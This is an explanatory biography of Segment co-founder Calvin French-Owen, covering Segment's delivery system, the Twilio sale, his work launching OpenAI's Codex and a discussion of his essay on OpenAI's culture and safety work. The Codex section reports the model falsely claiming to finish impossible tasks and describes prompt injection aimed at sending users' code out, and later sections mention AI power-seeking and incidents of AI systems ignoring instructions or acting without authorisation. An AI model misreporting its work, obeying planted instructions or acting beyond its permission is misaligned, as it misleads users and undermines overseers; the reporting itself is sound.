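# Calvin French-Owen: co-founder of Segment and engineer on OpenAI's Codex

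## From MIT to Segment and its sale to Twilio

Calvin French-Owen is an American software engineer who co-founded Segment, a customer data platform that collects records of what a company's users do and sends them to the company's other tools. He worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped launch Codex, its coding agent (a language model that reads, writes, runs and tests code in a loop to complete a task). Three weeks after leaving, he published *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), which matters to outsiders because it is a rare, detailed first-hand description of the company's culture, including its safety work.

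### Did he graduate from MIT?

French-Owen studied computer science at MIT, where he took several security classes. It is unclear from published biographies whether he graduated. His profile at MITCNC, the MIT alumni club of Northern California, is labeled "SB '12" (SB is MIT's abbreviation for a bachelor of science). A 2018 speaker biography from the software company Datadog says only that he "previously attended MIT".

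French-Owen almost certainly left MIT without the degree. Peter Reinhardt, his co-founder and Segment's chief executive, told the podcast Indie Hackers that he "dropped out with Calvin" to start the company. French-Owen was also on the recording and did not correct him, though he put it more mildly, saying they had decided to take some time off after junior year, the third of four. Reinhardt wrote in *One year since leaving MIT* that he had a year of coursework left. The "'12" matches the year French-Owen's class would have graduated, so it is probably a class year that somebody presented as a degree. A later biography from the conference organizer AI Council says only that he "studied CS at MIT".

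### From a classroom tool to an analytics library

French-Owen had known Reinhardt since a summer math camp in seventh grade, and at MIT the two roomed with Ilya Volodarsky. The fourth founder, Ian Storm Taylor, was a designer from the Rhode Island School of Design. French-Owen said in HackerNoon's *Founder Interviews* that they started the company because they wanted to work together and thought a startup would be cool. They signed the incorporation papers in a dorm kitchen in May 2011 and joined that summer's batch at Y Combinator, which funds and coaches young startups.

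Their product was ClassMetric, which would let students press a button on their laptops when they were confused in a lecture and show the professor a live graph of the class's confusion. Robert Morris, a Y Combinator partner who also taught, had told them he wanted such a button. But when his fellow partner Paul Graham asked him at the admission interview whether he would use it, Morris said no. Y Combinator accepted them anyway, and investors put in about $500,000. That fall the founders tried ClassMetric in classes at MIT, where students opened their laptops and went on Facebook instead of using it.

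The founders built their second product, an analytics tool, because existing tools made it hard to see how a class of 300 used their first product, ClassMetric, differently from a class of 25. The new tool split users into segments, which gave the company its name. They spent over a year on it and found nobody who depended on it. French-Owen later said this was because they didn't understand the customer, as none of them had ever run a website with serious traffic.

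The product that worked began in the founders' first week at Y Combinator, when they could not choose between Google Analytics and Mixpanel for measuring ClassMetric. The tools needed nearly the same data in slightly different forms, so the founders wrote about 100 lines of JavaScript that sent one record to all of them. Much later, companies kept refusing the team's own analytics tool because they already had Mixpanel. Volodarsky suggested giving them this library with the team's tool added as one more destination, and companies used the library but ignored the tool.

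By December 2012 they had spent half a million dollars and had nothing to show for it, as Graham pointed out to them on a walk. French-Owen and Taylor wrote a manifesto for building a business on the library, analytics.js. French-Owen credits Taylor with the initial idea. Reinhardt thought it was the worst idea he had ever seen. He proposed announcing it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, because he expected the test to rule it out. The post went up on December 12 and stayed at the top of the site all day. Within about a week the team had built a hosted version that let customers turn destinations on and off without changing the code.

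All of this comes from the founders, and the details differ between accounts. French-Owen remembers a launch file of about 200 lines; in the company history that Segment published in 2019, it has 400 lines and eight destinations. Sign-ups number about 500 in one account and thousands in another. The team has six to nine months of money at launch in the accounts from 2018 and 2019, but just a few weeks' worth in the description of David Rusenko's podcast episode *Segment* (2026). I would trust the older figures, if only because they make a less dramatic story.

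The product was free for nine months and then cost $10 a month. French-Owen and Reinhardt billed customers by running a script by hand. A sales adviser eventually threatened to quit unless Reinhardt asked one customer for $120,000 a year. The customer bargained him down to $18,000, 150 times the list price. A $2 million seed round in 2013 kept the company going, and by 2019, when it raised another $175 million, it had more than 350 employees and connected to over 250 tools.

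### How Segment delivers an event

Segment's appeal was that a company's engineers could write their tracking code once. When a shopper taps a button in a store's app, for example, the store's code calls Segment's library, which sends Segment's servers a small record containing an anonymous identifier for the shopper, the time, the name of the event, and context such as time zone and IP address. Segment queues the record and removes duplicates, which occur because the library resends a record whenever it doesn't receive the server's reply. Twilio's *Delivering billions of messages exactly once* puts these duplicates at about 0.6 percent of incoming events. Segment then checks which tools the store has switched on and sends each one a copy in the format it accepts.

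The last step is the hard one because the tools belong to other companies, and dozens of them are failing at any moment. In *Centrifuge* (2018), a post for Segment's engineering blog, French-Owen explained the problem by going through the designs Segment had outgrown.

The simplest design has a single queue. A worker process takes the next event, sends it to every tool the customer has chosen, and only then marks it as done. If one tool takes thirty seconds to answer, the worker waits thirty seconds, and events for working tools pile up behind it. French-Owen estimated that with more than 200 tools, each available 99.9 percent of the time, Segment would see an hour-long outage about once a day. His estimate is low. Availability of 99.9 percent allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, so outages across 200 tools could total nearly five hours a day if they never overlapped.

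Segment next gave each destination its own queue. A failure at Google Analytics then delayed only the events bound for it, but one customer's events could still delay another's. For example, a tool might accept 1,000 calls a second from each customer, and customer A might add 50,000 events to the queue at once. If the workers stay within the limit, customers B and C wait 50 seconds behind A. If they exceed it, the tool rejects A's surplus and the retries slow everyone down further. Moving A's surplus to a separate queue lets B and C through, but it requires copying huge amounts of data across the network.

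The obvious remedy, a separate queue for each pairing of a customer's data source with a destination, would have cost too much. Segment had 42,000 active sources, each sending to 2.1 destinations on average, so it would have needed about 88,000 queues. Amazon's SQS was the only queueing product the engineers found that could handle that many.

### Centrifuge

Centrifuge replaced the queues at this last stage with databases. A program can only take the next item off a queue, but it can read any rows from a database in any order. Changing the order of delivery therefore requires only a new query, without moving any data.

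Each job in Centrifuge is one event bound for one destination. A process called the Director accepts the job, writes it to a MySQL database, confirms receipt and makes the web request to the destination. If the destination accepts the event, the job is over. If it rejects the event as invalid, the Director discards the job, because resending the event would fail again. After a timeout or a server error, the Director schedules another attempt, waiting longer each time, and works on other jobs between attempts. After four hours without success, it moves the job to an archive for later processing.

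Most of the speed comes from keeping the databases simple. Only one Director writes to each database, so Directors never wait for each other's locks. They add a new row for every change in a job's state and never edit old rows. They also hold current jobs in memory and read from the database only to recover from a crash. Roughly every 30 minutes, the system moves the few unfinished jobs to another database and drops the old tables whole, which takes much less work than deleting rows one at a time.

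French-Owen reported 400,000 outbound requests a second, 2 million a second in load tests, and 340 billion jobs in the previous month. The monthly total averages about 130,000 jobs a second, so 400,000 is presumably the rate at busy times. Around 1.5 percent of all data got through only on a retry.

Centrifuge was tested on March 17, 2018, when a popular destination that normally took 16,000 requests a second began to fail. For about an hour and three quarters, successful calls ran as low as 15 percent of normal. Centrifuge held some 85 million events, roughly what the destination would have received in 90 minutes, and delivered them within half an hour after the destination recovered. According to French-Owen, Segment lost no data and deliveries to other destinations were unaffected. He acknowledged as a flaw that Centrifuge sent the struggling service about 100,000 requests a second at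 the peak, six times its usual load, which could make it harder for the service to recover.

In his post describing Centrifuge, French-Owen credits Rick Branson with the architecture and the name, and Achille Roussel with most of the core functionality. They were two of the five engineers who spent nine months on it.

### The work of a chief technology officer

French-Owen's part in Segment's engineering was largest at the start, when he and Volodarsky built the back end while Taylor handled design and Reinhardt handled money and customers. He managed the engineering team until the company hired a vice-president to manage and recruit. He told Cloudflare TV in late 2021 that he moved between problems after that. He built up the engineering blog to attract recruits, worked on the data-warehouse product and a little on the delivery systems, and finished on the developer platform and self-service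 sales. Security was a constant worry because Segment held other companies' customer data and he thought a leak could end the business. He credited colleagues with taking the infrastructure much further than the founders had.

Segment also had to decide how much effort to spend on new products. In his February 2025 essay "Upsides and Downsides", French-Owen gives a rule of thumb from the consultancy McKinsey: 60 percent on the existing product, 30 percent on emerging bets that should bring in revenue within a year, and 10 percent on more speculative new bets. His example of an emerging bet is Protocols, which checks that incoming data follows a customer's plan, and his example of a new bet is Personas, which builds audiences from the data.

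The reason for the split is that early and late customers want different things. Early adopters put up with faults because nothing else does the job, while later customers care about uptime, security and access controls. A mature company launching a new product has both kinds at once. Segment therefore tested new products with a few customers who were likely to pay a premium, and did not insist on solid infrastructure until a product had found some demand. French-Owen does not say how closely the company kept to the percentages, and it set them aside at least once for what he calls a "reliability reset", after several months of poor uptime.

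### The sale to Twilio

Twilio, which sells tools for building calls, texts and email into other software, agreed to buy Segment on October 12, 2020, and completed the purchase on November 2. Twilio (2020) announced the deal as worth about $3.2 billion in its Class A shares. The *Form 8-K* (2020) that Twilio filed with the US securities regulator shows that roughly a tenth was paid in cash. Segment's owners received 9,522,489 Twilio shares, except that smaller stockholders who weren't accredited investors and holders of vested stock units and some vested options received about $335 million in cash instead. Twilio also took over many employees' remaining options and stock units, and set aside about $40 million in new stock units to retain employees.

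Segment became a division of Twilio, led by Reinhardt. Twilio (2021) reported that Segment added $23 million of revenue in its first two months there. That is an annual pace of about $140 million, so the $3.2 billion purchase price was roughly 23 times annual revenue. Fifty Years, an investment firm, later counted 25,000 companies using Segment and about a trillion calls to its systems a month. By early 2022 the division was winning seven-figure contracts, according to a podcast description on Podbean, and Twilio was still publishing customer-data research under the Segment name in 2025. Usage and contract sizes are weak evidence of profit, so these figures don't settle whether the purchase was worth the price.

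### Between Segment and OpenAI

French-Owen left the company on the day the sale closed. In his farewell post, *A new adventure*, he said he would spend six months reading about subjects from education and AI to housing and climate change, and would share regular notes in a newsletter. A year later, he explained that he had liked the people and the business, but that collecting customer data was never the problem that interested him most.

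French-Owen continued his reading through 2021, with a break to coach about 100 startups as a visiting group partner for Y Combinator's summer batch. Michael Seibel (2021) announced the appointment that May. By the end of the year French-Owen was reading about fusion and geothermal drilling, and had built a rough prototype for exploring datasets too big for a spreadsheet. He also spent time with U.S. Digital Response, a nonpartisan nonprofit whose volunteer technologists help governments, according to his AI Council biography, which doesn't give dates or name a project. In May 2024 he joined OpenAI.

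## Building the Codex coding agent at OpenAI

French-Owen had doubts about taking the job. He had spent nine years running his own company, and at OpenAI he would have a boss and be a small part of something much larger. He kept quiet about joining in case it didn't work out. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, he writes that he wanted to get a feel for how OpenAI trained its models and where their abilities were heading, work with people he could learn from, and launch a great product.

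He stayed for just over a year. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) gives the same dates as he does, but it is weak confirmation because it is a write-up of his essay and also calls him an MIT graduate. His first project was an internal project related to ChatGPT Connectors, the feature that lets ChatGPT use a person's data from other applications, which was familiar work for a founder of Segment. He spent much of his last three months on Codex.

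### Seven weeks to launch

A coding agent runs tests on the code it writes and fixes what fails, while an ordinary chatbot leaves the testing to the user. The agent usually delivers its work as a pull request (PR), a proposed change to a shared body of code. Other developers can see which lines would change, ask for corrections, and merge the change into the shared code or close the request.

OpenAI has used the name Codex for several products. French-Owen worked on the web version, which runs on OpenAI's servers. A command-line tool, Codex CLI, came out a month before the web version, and OpenAI also gave the name to a model in 2021.

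In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. By February its staff had several internal tools that worked well, and they felt pressure to launch as other companies' coding products became popular. Small groups at OpenAI often started similar projects without asking permission, and French-Owen remembers three or four Codex prototypes. He came back early from leave to help. A week later, two teams merged somewhat chaotically and began the sprint to launch.

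The Codex team went from its first lines of code to the launch on May 16, 2025 in seven weeks. It had about eight engineers, about four researchers, two designers, two sales and marketing staff, and a product manager. When it needed more experienced engineers to meet the date, it asked ChatGPT's managers, and two joined the next day. Most of the team worked until 11 p.m. or midnight, and on many weekends. On the last night, five of them stayed until 4 a.m. deploying OpenAI's main server program, then returned for an 8 a.m. livestream.

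They built the software that runs each task in an isolated environment, sped up code downloads, fine-tuned a model for editing code, and handled the many operations of git, the standard system for tracking changes. French-Owen writes "we" about nearly all of this. He most clearly connects himself with forecasting how much computing capacity the launch would need. He learned to start from the response times users required and work back to the hardware, because each new model could change the load completely. The GPUs for one niche Codex feature cost as much as Segment's entire infrastructure.

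Seven weeks is very fast, but the team had prototypes to learn from, and French-Owen credits other OpenAI groups with the container service, training work and infrastructure that Codex relied on. He also calls the result "freely available", but at launch it was a research preview for business customers and subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got it on June 3. His list of what the team built includes internet access for the agent, which users couldn't turn on until that day.

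### How Codex carried out a task

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the example of a bug that made the /diff command fail on filenames with special characters. To get it fixed, a developer would open Codex from ChatGPT's sidebar, choose the repository (the project's stored code), describe the bug and click "Code". An "Ask" button was for questions about the code. The programmer Simon Willison noted on launch day, in *OpenAI Codex* (2025), that this mode started faster because it used a read-only copy.

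Codex then created a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers, and copied the repository into it. A setup script downloaded any other software the project needed. Codex then cut the container's internet connection, and the model started working on the task.

The model worked by issuing commands. It could search for the code that handled filenames, change it, run the tests and use any errors to try again. It also read files named AGENTS.md, in which developers explain how to navigate their code and which checks to run. OpenAI's standing instructions required the model to run every check listed there, even after a trivial change, and to save its work in the project's version history. OpenAI said a task typically took between 1 and 30 minutes, and Willison put it at about eight to ten minutes.

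At the end of a task, the developer received a diff (a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code) and a log of the model's actions. In the model's summary, statements about the code linked to the relevant lines, and statements that tests had passed linked to the terminal output. The developer could ask for revisions, copy the change to their own computer or have Codex open a pull request.

Every task had its own container, so a developer could start many tasks at once and compare the results. French-Owen considered this the biggest difference from other tools. OpenAI's own engineers mostly gave Codex repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming things and writing tests. At Superhuman, one of the companies that tried Codex before launch, product managers made small code changes themselves and needed an engineer only to review them.

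### Training and safeguards

Codex ran on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI trained it further on real coding tasks with reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts and rewards the better ones. OpenAI wanted the model to write code in a human style, follow instructions closely, and keep running tests until they passed.

In early testing, the model often claimed to have completed tasks that were impossible, for example because they involved code that did not exist. OpenAI responded by building training environments with something wrong in them, such as a missing file that the task depended on. It penalized the model for reports that didn't match its actions and rewarded it for acknowledging what was missing. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the model correctly said that it couldn't complete such tasks 15 percent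 of the time before this training and 85 percent afterward, though the test cases were artificial. False reports are especially harmful in a product like Codex because users come back only when the work is supposed to be finished.

OpenAI also planned for coding mistakes, users who wanted malware, and prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material a model reads to make it follow their instructions. Cutting off internet access helped with all three. The model could not attack a website, accidentally erase a remote database, or read a web page containing malicious instructions. If it found such instructions in the repository itself, it could not send the user's code to anyone. OpenAI also trained the model against these risks. In its tests, codex-1 ignored 98 percent of prompt injections and refused 97 percent of a large artificial set of malware requests. An internal safety group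 decided that the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities in any of the three areas it tracks.

The ban on internet access lasted 18 days. OpenAI later explained in its safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex that it had started with the cautious setting while it gathered feedback, and that users said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves. When users turned access on, safety depended much more on the model's training and on their reading the diff.

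### The bet on asynchronous work

The best-known alternatives in early 2025, the AI code editor Cursor and Anthropic's command-line agent Claude Code, kept the developer closely involved in the work. The Codex team bet that people would eventually treat an agent like a co-worker, sending it a message, letting it work alone for a while and getting back a pull request.

Users could watch Codex's progress, but the launch version gave them no way to correct it partway through. OpenAI described this as a missing feature it would soon add. In his September 2025 post "You Still Need to Think", French-Owen makes the hands-off design sound more deliberate. He says the team didn't want users watching the agent run terminal commands, because the model works very differently from a person. Someone who judged each command by what a human would do might well interrupt a run that was going fine. The team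 wanted users to focus on judging the result.

He called this a gamble, since the models of July 2025 could work for minutes at a time but not for hours. A ten-minute wait is annoying but too short to get much else done. If the agent has misunderstood the request, the user finds out only at the end.

Since then, agents have become able to work unaided for much longer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* describes a model from November 2025 that can work over millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single task. OpenAI had tested codex-1 with a context window of 192,000 tokens, the amount of text it could take into account at once. The newer model gets past such limits by compaction, which shortens the record of a long session so that work can continue. By February 2026, French-Owen was trying to give Codex three or four tasks before bed, to review in the morning.

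By then, however, he was using the web version only occasionally and wrote that he was "more and more tied to the CLI" (command line). He had already reported in August 2025 that most of his engineering friends named Claude Code as the tool that made coding more fun. He still believed in background work, and ideally wanted an agent that runs constantly while its user nudges it in new directions. Nudging the agent as it runs is a real change from the 2025 design.

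His experience with command-line agents also shows an advantage of Codex's cloud design. The agents sometimes ran for only a few minutes before asking him to approve something, and he didn't trust them to work overnight with permission checks off. The best workaround he knew was to run them in an isolated environment, which Codex had provided from the start.

OpenAI had hedged its bet by predicting in its launch post that live collaboration and delegation would merge. By September 2025, a Codex extension for code editors let users run a task locally or hand it off to the cloud. French-Owen had worked on that team too. OpenAI seems to have been right that people would hand over longer tasks, but at least premature in expecting them to do so from a web page with no way to steer the agent.

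### Checking the 630,000 pull requests

French-Owen wrote that Codex had generated 630,000 public pull requests in the 53 days since its launch, or about 11,900 a day. He took the number from PRarena, a tracker run by Albert Avetisian. Willison (2025) explains in *aavetis/PRarena* that the tracker searches the code-hosting site GitHub every three hours for pull requests it can attribute to particular agents.

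The total is credible. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced a dataset, AIDev, that contains 411,621 Codex pull requests from launch to June 22. At that average of about 11,100 a day, Codex would have opened roughly 590,000 by day 53 even without growth. The check is only partly independent, because Li, Zhang and Hassan adapted their search terms from PRarena's.

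His claim of "about 78k" per engineer is much less meaningful. It divides the total by the eight engineers and leaves out the rest of the team. Dividing by the whole team of 17 gives about 37,000, and he thanks 19 other core team members at the end of the essay. In any case, the users decided what to ask for. AIDev links the Codex pull requests to 41,619 developers, which is around ten pull requests per developer. Pull requests also vary enormously in size and effort. One developer in the dataset opened 164 in three days with an agent's help, after opening 176 in three years without one.

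Using a search much like PRarena's, Willison counted 1.9 million pull requests from Codex by October 1, 2025, of which 1.6 million, or 84 percent, had been merged. In the AIDev data on well-known projects, those with more than 500 stars (GitHub's version of likes), developers had accepted 65.3 percent of Codex's pull requests, compared with 76.8 percent of those by humans. Some of that gap exists because more of Codex's pull requests were still open. Among those that developers had either accepted or rejected, the acceptance rates were about 75 percent for Codex and 83 percent for humans.

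*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) later extended the collection to August 1 and added detailed records for repositories with more than 100 stars. In that larger group, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that developers merged 82.6 percent of Codex's pull requests, the highest rate of the five agents. Cursor was next with 65.2 percent, and GitHub's Copilot was last with 43 percent.

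These rankings overstate how well Codex performs. Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, another tracker, notes that Copilot opens a draft pull request before anyone has approved the work, whereas Codex waits for its user's approval, so users can discard bad results from Codex before they are counted. Logicstar also finds that people mostly use Codex in repositories with ten stars or fewer, where the person who requested a change is probably often the one who merges it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated Claude's odds of a merge at 1.9 times Codex's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

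The comparison with humans in popular repositories is more informative. Codex had a lower acceptance rate there, even though its users had already screened its work and 21 percent of its pull requests were for documentation, which reviewers accept readily, compared with 8 percent of humans'. The median time to acceptance was 18 minutes for Codex's pull requests and 3.9 hours for humans'. Li and colleagues worry that the shorter time reflects superficial review, but it may also be because users had read the diff before opening the request.

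The cloud version has kept growing. The tracking site Amplifying estimates that it opened 172,000 public pull requests in the week ending August 23, 2026. That is about 24,600 a day, roughly twice the rate French-Owen reported. Amplifying also estimates that developers merged 87.5 percent of its pull requests over an eight-week period. In the site's latest sample, 5,602 people had opened 12,600 pull requests. Codex must have many more users in total, because the sample includes only some of the cloud users, and work done with the command-line tool appears on GitHub under the developer's own name.

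## His account of OpenAI's culture and safety work

French-Owen wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI*, published on July 15, 2025, that there was no personal drama behind his departure and that he was "deeply conflicted" about it. He had found it hard to go from running his own company to being one of 3,000 employees, and he wanted a fresh start. He also thought the quality of the work might well draw him back.

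Willison linked to the essay the day it came out and said it was crammed with details about OpenAI's internal culture that he hadn't seen anywhere else. Many of those details therefore have no second source.

### A company that tripled in size

OpenAI had a little over 1,000 people when French-Owen joined and more than 3,000 a year later. By then he was in the top 30 percent by length of service. He wrote that growth this fast breaks everything, including reporting lines, hiring and the way people communicate. Nearly every leader was doing a very different job than two or three years earlier. He guessed that this change alone explained about 70 percent of leaders' departures, which outsiders tend to see as drama.

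Research ran from the bottom up. When he arrived and asked for the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though there was by the time he left. The head of the Codex team told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Most research happened because somebody got a researcher deeply interested in a problem, and researchers usually ignored problems that seemed boring or already solved. French-Owen admired the system and thought the best ideas tended to win, even when the people behind them were bad at presentations and office politics.

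Staff did everything on Slack, a workplace chat program, and he received about ten emails in his time there. He couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. The company split Slack into workspaces with different permissions and guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. Even so, he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had told its own staff. Employees watched Twitter closely, and a viral post about OpenAI had a good chance of reaching someone who would act on it. He wrote that nearly every other cost was negligible compared with GPUs, the chips that train and run the models.

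One Hacker News reader wrote that a bottom-up culture also leaves some people feeling rudderless, because nobody has made a plan or set aside work for them. The same reader said that a company that changes direction quickly could equally be a chaotic one whose executives have no consistent vision. French-Owen himself was unlikely to feel rudderless. A former Segment colleague recalled in the discussion that he had always picked his own projects there and worked on them intensely. An experienced founder probably gets more out of a company without a roadmap than a new graduate does.

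French-Owen also wrote that everyone he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing. The Hacker News reader replied that this is true of almost every company that ends up making morally questionable decisions, because good people rationalize them. Other readers suspected him of wanting to stay on good terms with a powerful company. An OpenAI employee answered that the company had dropped the terms under which it could cancel former employees' vested shares. French-Owen doesn't say in the essay whether he owns OpenAI shares. His criticisms are easier to trust than his praise because he had little to gain from making them.

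### What speed did to the code

Most of OpenAI's code was in one giant repository, largely in Python. Nobody enforced a common style, so the repository contained both libraries that Google veterans had designed for huge scale and throwaway notebooks by people fresh from their PhDs. There was no central architecture committee either. Whichever team planned to do the work made the decision. This let teams start immediately but also led several of them to solve the same problem separately. French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues and running agent loops.

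The main server program had become "a bit of a dumping ground". The automated tests on the main version of the code broke more often than he expected, and could take half an hour even when run in parallel. He blamed an engineering team that had grown very quickly without many tools, and said other teams at OpenAI were working hard to fix this. He concluded that the more developers share a codebase, the more guardrails it needs to keep the main version working and make the code hard to misuse.

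He compared OpenAI to early Meta because it had a hugely popular app, young infrastructure and a desire to move fast. Many of OpenAI's engineers came from Meta, and the company had built its own version of TAO, the system Meta uses to store the connections between its users. OpenAI also built a lot in-house because it ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where he considered only three services trustworthy.

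### What he wrote about safety

French-Owen devotes one paragraph to safety. He begins by saying that it is "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading Zvi or LessWrong. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long weekly newsletter about AI, and LessWrong is a forum where many members fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

French-Owen claims that a large number of people at OpenAI work on safety systems. He gives no figure, so "large" is hard to test, but the claim is plausible. OpenAI had a department called safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke ran it from 2024 and that his work included alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The safety training and testing behind Codex also support the claim.

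He also says he saw more focus on practical risks than on theoretical ones. He counts hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, bioweapons, self-harm and prompt injection as practical risks. The theoretical ones are an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors, and power-seeking, in which an AI gathers resources and influence for its own ends. The practical risks mostly involve people misusing a model or a model giving harmful answers, while the theoretical ones involve AI that people can no longer control. Practical risks can still be catastrophic, since a bioweapon could kill millions.

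As a product engineer, French-Owen would probably have seen more of the practical safety work. The people working on malware requests and prompt injection had reason to deal with the Codex team. Researchers studying power-seeking had much less reason to talk to him, and OpenAI's internal secrecy would have hidden more of their work. His impression could therefore be accurate for the people around him without being true of the whole company.

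However, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who works on existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future), gave much the same account. He wrote on LessWrong that there "just isn't that much" work on these risks at OpenAI. He expected fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment research he considers important. This fits French-Owen's description of researchers who choose their own problems. If nobody assigns the work, the amount of research on theoretical risks depends on what people find interesting and what the company rewards.

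Gao's job also supports the third claim, that some people do work on theoretical risks. French-Owen acknowledged this work and wrote only that these risks were "not the focus".

The dispute over safety at OpenAI had begun well before then. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team for controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, the month French-Owen joined. Fortune (2025) quotes his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had focused on long-term risks had left.

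French-Owen doesn't contradict them. A company can employ many people to stop harmful uses of its products while losing those who worry about superintelligence. His second claim is roughly what one would expect from a newcomer after those departures. However, Leike's statement shows the limits of explaining most departures by growth, since he had led safety research at OpenAI and said he left because of a disagreement over priorities.

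### What the critics were worried about

Mowshowitz and LessWrong's regulars worry about whether OpenAI's methods will still work on AI far more capable than today's. They mostly don't argue that the company neglects hate speech or prompt injection.

Mowshowitz had set out his case a few months earlier in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a reply to a page on which OpenAI explained its approach. He praised the page for its openness and clarity but disputed three assumptions behind it: that AI will remain a tool under human direction; that ordinary economic life will continue, with people keeping their property and basic rights; and that progress will come without sudden jumps. He thinks the first is possible in principle, but that competition will push people to hand over control as soon as human involvement slows the work down.

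The third assumption matters most for French-Owen's division between practical and theoretical risks. OpenAI argued that if progress is continuous, the best way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it. Work on practical risks would then also help OpenAI prepare for the theoretical ones. Mowshowitz accepted gradual release for the time being, but only if OpenAI also uses it to work out when to stop. He expects some safety methods to fail at higher levels of capability, just when failure becomes more dangerous. If he is right, a large staff working on present harms is weak evidence that OpenAI is ready for later ones.

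He also worried that people might gradually lose control by giving AI systems more and more authority because each step brings a local benefit. This danger fits neither of French-Owen's categories, since it could happen without anyone misusing a model or any model seeking power.

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is harsher. MIRI is a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also started LessWrong, though the piece speaks only for its individual author. It objects that OpenAI plans to use AI to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence while admitting that this is "not yet proven". It also notes that OpenAI presented research from 2022 as an example of a safety method that scales, although the company wrote in 2023 that its then-current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. It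 argues that OpenAI should prove that its plan is safe before going ahead, and stop racing in the meantime.

These arguments are about OpenAI's strategy, so French-Owen's observations about staffing don't rebut them. Mowshowitz noticed this when he replied to the essay two days later in *AI #125*. He was glad to hear French-Owen's impression, but wrote that "their safety focus is not my safety focus." He could believe that a lot of safety work went unpublished, but he couldn't judge work he couldn't see, and he thought keeping it private risked making it less valuable.

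In the same issue, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for running more safety tests before releasing a model that anyone would be able to download, even though this delayed the release. He believed the company's explanation because it had incentives not to delay. The delay supports French-Owen's first claim better than any headcount would, since it shows that safety work could hold up a launch. But it didn't change Mowshowitz's wider view, and in *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he still argued that modest prudence may not be enough.

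### Why safety work stays unpublished

French-Owen's fourth claim, that most of OpenAI's safety work is unpublished, led Rauno Arike to ask on LessWrong what was stopping the company from publishing it. Arike thought OpenAI could publish most of this work without giving away secrets about its models, and that doing so would improve its reputation.

Gao replied that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, and that the unpublished work is mostly on practical risks. Gao and French-Owen could both be right, even though they seem to disagree. Suppose OpenAI had 100 safety projects, 90 on practical risks and 10 on theoretical ones. If it published 20 of the 90 and 8 of the 10, it would have published most of its theoretical work but only 28 percent of the total.

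Gao guessed that OpenAI values putting things into its products more than writing papers. He said he had never met resistance to publishing on existential risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, replied that he had encountered it on a few projects. Gao then acknowledged that his own experience was probably unusual and that, from what he had heard, others had probably been blocked.

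*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay written soon afterward, includes this exchange and further testimony. A former OpenAI policy researcher said the approval process had grown more burdensome over several years, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. Another former employee said the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. The essay suggests that most unpublished work at AI companies probably stays unpublished because of the time and effort publishing takes, but that companies may also hold research back to stay ahead of competitors or avoid bad publicity.

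OpenAI is not the only company that does this. The essay cites a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. A researcher at Anthropic said staff there were "generally very free to publish things", though they weighed the benefit against the effort.

French-Owen's call for OpenAI to release more is reasonable, but it suits some of the practical risks he lists better than others. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a bioweapon would be useful to people trying to make one. Methods for protecting users at risk of self-harm are much less open to misuse, and other companies could use them straight away.

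### What has changed since

OpenAI has continued to publish system cards, the safety reports that come with its models, including cards for later versions of Codex. Outsiders can't tell whether most of its safety work is still private by counting publications, because they don't know how much safety work OpenAI does. The testimony of people who have worked there is still the best evidence for this claim.

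OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams at least twice since the essay. In July 2026, Stan reports, it merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, who became VP of Research and Safety, and Heidecke left. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. Critics could see this as a loss of independence, but it could also bring safety staff closer to the researchers who build the models. The change alone doesn't show which has happened.

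The *Financial Times* reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the report gives no reason to think that fewer people work on safety. OpenAI also said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. Self-improvement is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, so at least one of French-Owen's theoretical risks now has a leader. This supports his claim that some people work on such risks, but it doesn't show how many.

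By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had also published reports on 19 incidents in which its AI systems ignored instructions or took unauthorized actions, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The reports are a real step toward the openness French-Owen asked for, though they are not the same as research that might prevent further incidents. They also don't show how OpenAI divided its staff between practical and theoretical risks in 2025.

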